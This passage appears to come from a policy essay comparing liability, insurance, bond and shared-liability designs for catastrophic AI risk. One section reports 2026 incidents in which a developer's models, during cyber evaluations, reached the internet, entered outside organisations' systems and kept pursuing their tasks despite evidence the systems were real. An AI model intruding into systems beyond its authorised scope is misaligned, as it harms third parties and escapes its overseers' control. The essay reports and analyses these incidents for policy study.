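If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss and the company has $40 billion in assets, near misses have to be at least 250 times as likely as the catastrophe for fines on them to cover the expected loss. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, one near miss every 40 years is enough.

A $40 billion penalty that comes once in 40 years is itself a rare and ruinous loss, which managers may ignore for the reasons given earlier. The scheme would probably influence them much more if near misses happened every year or two and each brought a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

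Fining near misses also works less well for extinction risks, because the fine can exceed what a developer is able to pay. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. A fine of that size for a first near miss would bankrupt a developer with $40 billion and recover only half the expected loss.

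A developer might also prevent near misses without reducing the underlying danger, which Weil calls a failure mode to worry about. Suppose it cuts the expected number of near misses from two a year to 0.2 without making the catastrophe any less likely. The charge for each near miss should then rise from $500 million to $5 billion. If the court doesn't notice the change and still charges $500 million, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion a year to $100 million.

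As a practical shortcut, Weil suggests measuring total compensable harm by what the model has done. The developer would then pay the whole $1 billion if it had any near misses and nothing if it had none. This is close to the right amount when near misses are common. But if they average 0.2 a year, the developer has only about an 18 per cent chance of having one, so its expected payment is about $180 million.

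Some ways of avoiding near-miss penalties would make the world more dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that victims can trace a cyberattack more easily to a model hosted by its developer, which can keep logs, than to one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing a model's weights could therefore reduce the number of near misses that courts connect to its developer.

### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

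In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into an outside company, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been instructed that they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data. It had disclosed a fourth incident by early September.

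These incidents suggest that near misses are not especially rare, at least in computer security. Three in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, and developers run many tests. But frequent warnings about hacking don't show that a model able to help design a biological weapon would give any warning before someone used it.

Courts would have struggled to make Anthropic pay near-miss damages, because the victims seem to have lost little and punitive damages can rarely be a large multiple of the loss. If each of the four organisations had spent $200,000 checking its systems, their losses would total $800,000, and a $1 billion award for the catastrophic risk would be 1,250 times that. An organisation that had lost nothing might have no claim. A fine that didn't depend on losses would suit incidents like these better.

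The two sides would also disagree about how much danger the incidents revealed. Anthropic's lawyers could say that a network setting caused them, and that correcting it would prevent a repeat without affecting the risk of catastrophe. On that view, *E*ₚ is close to zero. The victims' experts could reply that the setting doesn't explain why the models kept going after they reached the internet. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The experts' argument seems stronger the more dangerous the same tendency would be in a more capable model, but a jury would still have to turn that argument into a probability.

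Detection is the most serious difficulty. Xinhua reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. At $500 million per incident, searching its own records would have cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, while not searching might have cost it nothing. Anthropic also agreed to an eight-week investigation by the evaluator METR, with access to transcripts and staff, which a developer facing such penalties might refuse. Near-miss penalties would therefore need large discounts for developers that look for incidents and report them.

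### Paying for the risk every year

Insurance can make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if there is never a near miss. The premium is due every year, so it affects managers who will leave before any disaster. It also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the estimate of the developer's leaders, who may be too optimistic.

In the earlier example, a developer with $40 billion declined to spend $300 million a year on halving a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, because this would save it only $200 million a year. Suppose the law also requires it to carry $20 billion of liability insurance. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. Adding this $100 million saving to the original $200 million means the precaution breaks even, and slightly more cover would make it worthwhile.

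This works only if the insurer lowers the premium for developers that take the precaution. If it charges every developer the same, the developer still declines the precaution even though it saves $200 million.

Insurance can also reduce care, because people take more risks when someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer would pay the whole bill for a $15 billion accident, so the developer would have less reason to prevent one. The $100 billion disaster would still cost the developer everything, so moral hazard isn't a problem there.

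Trout says insurers can address this by making the insured company pay part of each loss, inspecting its operations, setting premiums according to its risk, and refusing to cover it or to pay claims if it breaks their conditions. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects the greatest benefit from insuring catastrophes that hit outsiders, because a company's customers put so little pressure on it to prevent them.

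### The warning from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers failed to make companies safer from hackers and would probably fail with AI for the same reasons.

Cyber insurers lacked data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The data insurers had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

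Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and any insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor. So they set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less, as in the example where the developer declined the precaution.

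Cyber insurers also did not know which safeguards worked best. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did more to limit companies' liability than to reduce their risk. They would prefer governments to require AI companies to report incidents, which would give insurers and regulators better data.

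Their argument is strongest for the thousands of businesses that use AI. An insurer of a handful of frontier developers could afford to place engineers at each one rather than rely on a questionnaire. But it would have even less data on AI catastrophes than cyber insurers had on ransomware, and no agreed list of effective safeguards.

Insurers are also becoming more reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A developer without cover pays no yearly premium for the risk, so it goes back to comparing the cost of a precaution with a penalty it may never pay. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect ban the model for all developers except those rich enough to insure themselves. Lawmakers might want that result, but they should decide on it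 openly.

### An insurer that the developers own

Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement would make little difference, because developers would buy limited policies for routine risks from insurers that compete by demanding little of them. Trout prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and expects it to encourage the few major developers to insure with a single specialised company, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned to meet the requirement, since the developer would then only be insuring itself with its own money.

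Trout's employer, which underwrites AI risks, has a commercial interest in more AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

A single insurer has clear advantages over the cyber insurance market. A developer couldn't leave for a less demanding competitor, and the insurer would see incidents from every member. Members would also want each other to be careful, because one member's disaster would use up everyone's money.

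But the members would also govern the insurer, and each might prefer lenient inspections of itself to strict inspections of everyone. A new developer would need its rivals' approval to operate. The mutual also couldn't fully cover the worst disasters. If five members each contributed $10 billion, half of a $100 billion loss would remain unpaid. A mutual could therefore do more to improve developers' judgement and vigilance than their ability to pay.

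### Bonds and the nuclear regime

A bond is simpler than insurance because nobody has to estimate the risk to hold one. The developer sets money aside, or pays a guarantor to promise it, and forfeits the money if its model causes harm. Texas requires oil and gas producers to provide financial security so that the state can plug wells they abandon. If the developer posts the money itself, there is no moral hazard, because its own money is at stake.

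A bond makes a developer's assets easier to collect but doesn't add to them. If the developer with $40 billion deposits $20 billion of it, it still has only $40 billion to lose and still declines the $300 million precaution. But it can't spend the deposit, promise it to suppliers or move it out of victims' reach, and a small company that can't post the bond has to stay out of the riskiest work. A $20 billion bond would have prevented the last section's competitor, which had $10 billion, from taking over the dangerous service that a richer developer had closed.

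However, tying up money in a bond is expensive. If the deposit earns 4 per cent and investors could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, a $20 billion bond costs $1.2 billion a year, four times as much as the precaution. The bond would also keep out small companies, even safe ones.

American nuclear operators have both insurance and a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to roughly $16 billion in all. The law caps their liability at that point and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest. The gap could be large. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

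The nuclear regime guarantees victims some money quickly. But it also caps operators' liability, so they have no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 billion or $200 billion, and the regime relies on safety regulators to prevent the worst accidents. Weil rejects it as a model for AI because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody could yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. An AI version would therefore need a much higher cap, or none.

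Nuclear law channels claims to the plant's operator instead of its many suppliers, a feature that may still be worth copying. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm best when the law makes one party liable, without proof of fault.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, all the others should pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the funds that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

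In the running example, the developer pays $40 billion of the $100 billion loss and its rivals owe $60 billion. The $300 million precaution still saves the developer $200 million a year, but it now also saves the rivals a combined $300 million a year. The rivals could give the developer $100 million towards the precaution and still come out well ahead. The industry as a whole now has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, up to the limit of its combined wealth.

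Friedman thinks developers might respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing on common practices and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. This could also ease the race for market share, because developers would have a stronger financial reason to agree to slow down.

To avoid moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the rivals pay only after the developer that caused the disaster had run out of money, so the developer would lose as much as it would today. Friedman also considers making the rivals pay sooner, in case a developer is too valuable to bankrupt. If the rivals paid everything above $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $50 million a year, and the rivals would have to persuade or pay it to spend more than that on the precaution. To fix this, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer has to repay.

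The shares are a weak point because they are based on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on containment would owe the same share as before. Including inspection results would improve the formula, but that brings back the problem of finding an inspector who can judge the risk.

Rivals may also be poor inspectors. They would need access to each other's models and security, which developers guard closely, and each would be tempted to leave the inspecting to the others. With a 30 per cent share, a rival would save $90 million a year if the developer took the precaution, slightly less than the $100 million it would need to pay for the precaution alone. Some rivals might exaggerate a competitor's dangers to delay its next release. As Friedman says, the scheme also does nothing if courts rarely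 hold developers liable.

A catastrophe could cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. That is far more than the developers' combined net assets, and an engineered virus could be worse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the institute's model bill, which would share the cost more narrowly, among only the frontier developers in one model's chain of development. A company that built on another's model would then care how safe that model was. But a competitor with no part in the model would owe nothing, so the bill would do less than Friedman's scheme to make developers watch each other. The bill is easier to defend as fair, because everyone who pays had some part in making the model.

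### Safe harbours that stop short

Lawmakers can limit a safe harbour so that a certified developer still has a reason to prevent catastrophes. One way is to end the immunity above a set level of harm, as in the optional version of Ball's proposal.

In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion gets a weak certificate by running tests that cost $100 million a year and cut the chance of disaster from 1 to 0.9 per cent. With full immunity, it ran the tests and took no further precautions. If the immunity covers only the first $500 million of harm, and the developer is strictly liable for everything above that, it expects to pay a total of about $995 million a year if it only runs the tests, and about $798 million if it also takes the $300 million precaution. It therefore takes the precaution, as it would with no safe harbour, and keeps its protection against everyday lawsuits.

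The developer should pay only for harm above the $500 million threshold. If it had to pay for all the harm once the total passed that threshold, a few dollars of extra damage could cost it half a billion dollars, and both sides would spend heavily on arguing about the total.

A threshold does nothing for a developer that can't pay. For such a developer, lawmakers could replace the immunity above the threshold with a presumption that a certified developer was careful, which victims could try to disprove. Suppose they would succeed 70 per cent of the time if the developer had only run the tests, and 10 per cent of the time if it had taken the full precaution. (The small amount of immunity below the threshold hardly affects the totals, so the table leaves it out.)

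| Developer's choice | Yearly cost with $40 billion in assets | Yearly cost with $100 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, strictly liable, no precautions | $400 million | $1 billion |
| No certificate, strictly liable, full precaution | $500 million | $800 million |
| Certificate, tests only | $352 million | $730 million |
| Certificate and full precaution | $320 million | $350 million |

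Both developers take the full precaution, although the certificate requires only the tests. Under strict liability, the poorer one would have done nothing. Ramakrishnan makes the related point that when care can reduce liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better safeguards may save it from bankruptcy. They can't say this if the company would owe the full amount however careful it was.

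The result depends on victims being able to prove carelessness, and they would need the developer's records to do that. It also leaves victims bearing most of the remaining risk, so the developer still has too little reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

Another way to limit a safe harbour is to cancel it retroactively. After a disaster, an investigator would re-examine the developer's certificate. If the certifier should have refused it, the developer would lose its immunity from the day the certificate was issued. If a developer can pay for the disaster and expects a 70 per cent chance of cancellation, choosing a lenient certifier's cheap certificate would still leave it with $630 million a year in expected damages.

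Retroactive cancellation makes certificates less reliable, which hurts developers who chose a certifier in good faith. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by cancelling only for very large harms, and only for flaws that the developer knew about or should have noticed. They should also limit cancellation to the developer that caused the harm, to avoid the problem described earlier of exposing a certifier's other clients at the same time. If cancellation required proof of fraud, it would apply to developers that lied but not to those that honestly followed a flawed standard.

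### The designs compared

The table assumes that each design operates alone, but several could work together. For instance, insurance could pay for losses up to a set level, and near-miss fines could address the risk of larger losses.

| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages (Weil) | Developers can ignore losses they could never pay | Hidden incidents, and dangers that give no warning | Courts can estimate the risk, and near misses cause losses that victims can prove |
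| Near-miss fines | The same, even when victims lose little | Hidden incidents, and dangers that give no warning | Developers that report incidents pay much less |
| Mandatory insurance | Short tenure and optimistic leaders | Losses above the policy limit | Insurers can recognise good precautions and charge less for them |
| Mutual insurer (Trout) | Insurers competing to be lenient | Losses above the members' contributions, and members going easy on themselves | The law requires cover for catastrophes and bars insurers owned by one developer |
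| Bond | Assets that victims can't reach, and small companies taking on large risks | Losses above the developer's wealth | The riskiest work is worth the cost of the idle money |
| Nuclear-style pool | Victims waiting for compensation | Losses above the cap | Regulators already know how to prevent the worst accidents |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | One developer's inability to pay, and some of the pressure to race | Losses above the industry's wealth | Rivals can inspect each other, and courts hold developers liable |
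| Immunity only below a threshold | Weak standards, for developers that can pay | Developers that can't pay | The developer owes only the harm above the threshold |
| Presumption of care above a threshold | Weak standards, and some developers that can't pay in full | Risk that remains after reasonable care | Victims can obtain the developer's records |
| Retroactive cancellation | Lenient certifiers | Developers that can't pay, and honest mistakes in the standard | Someone independent re-examines the certificate after a disaster |
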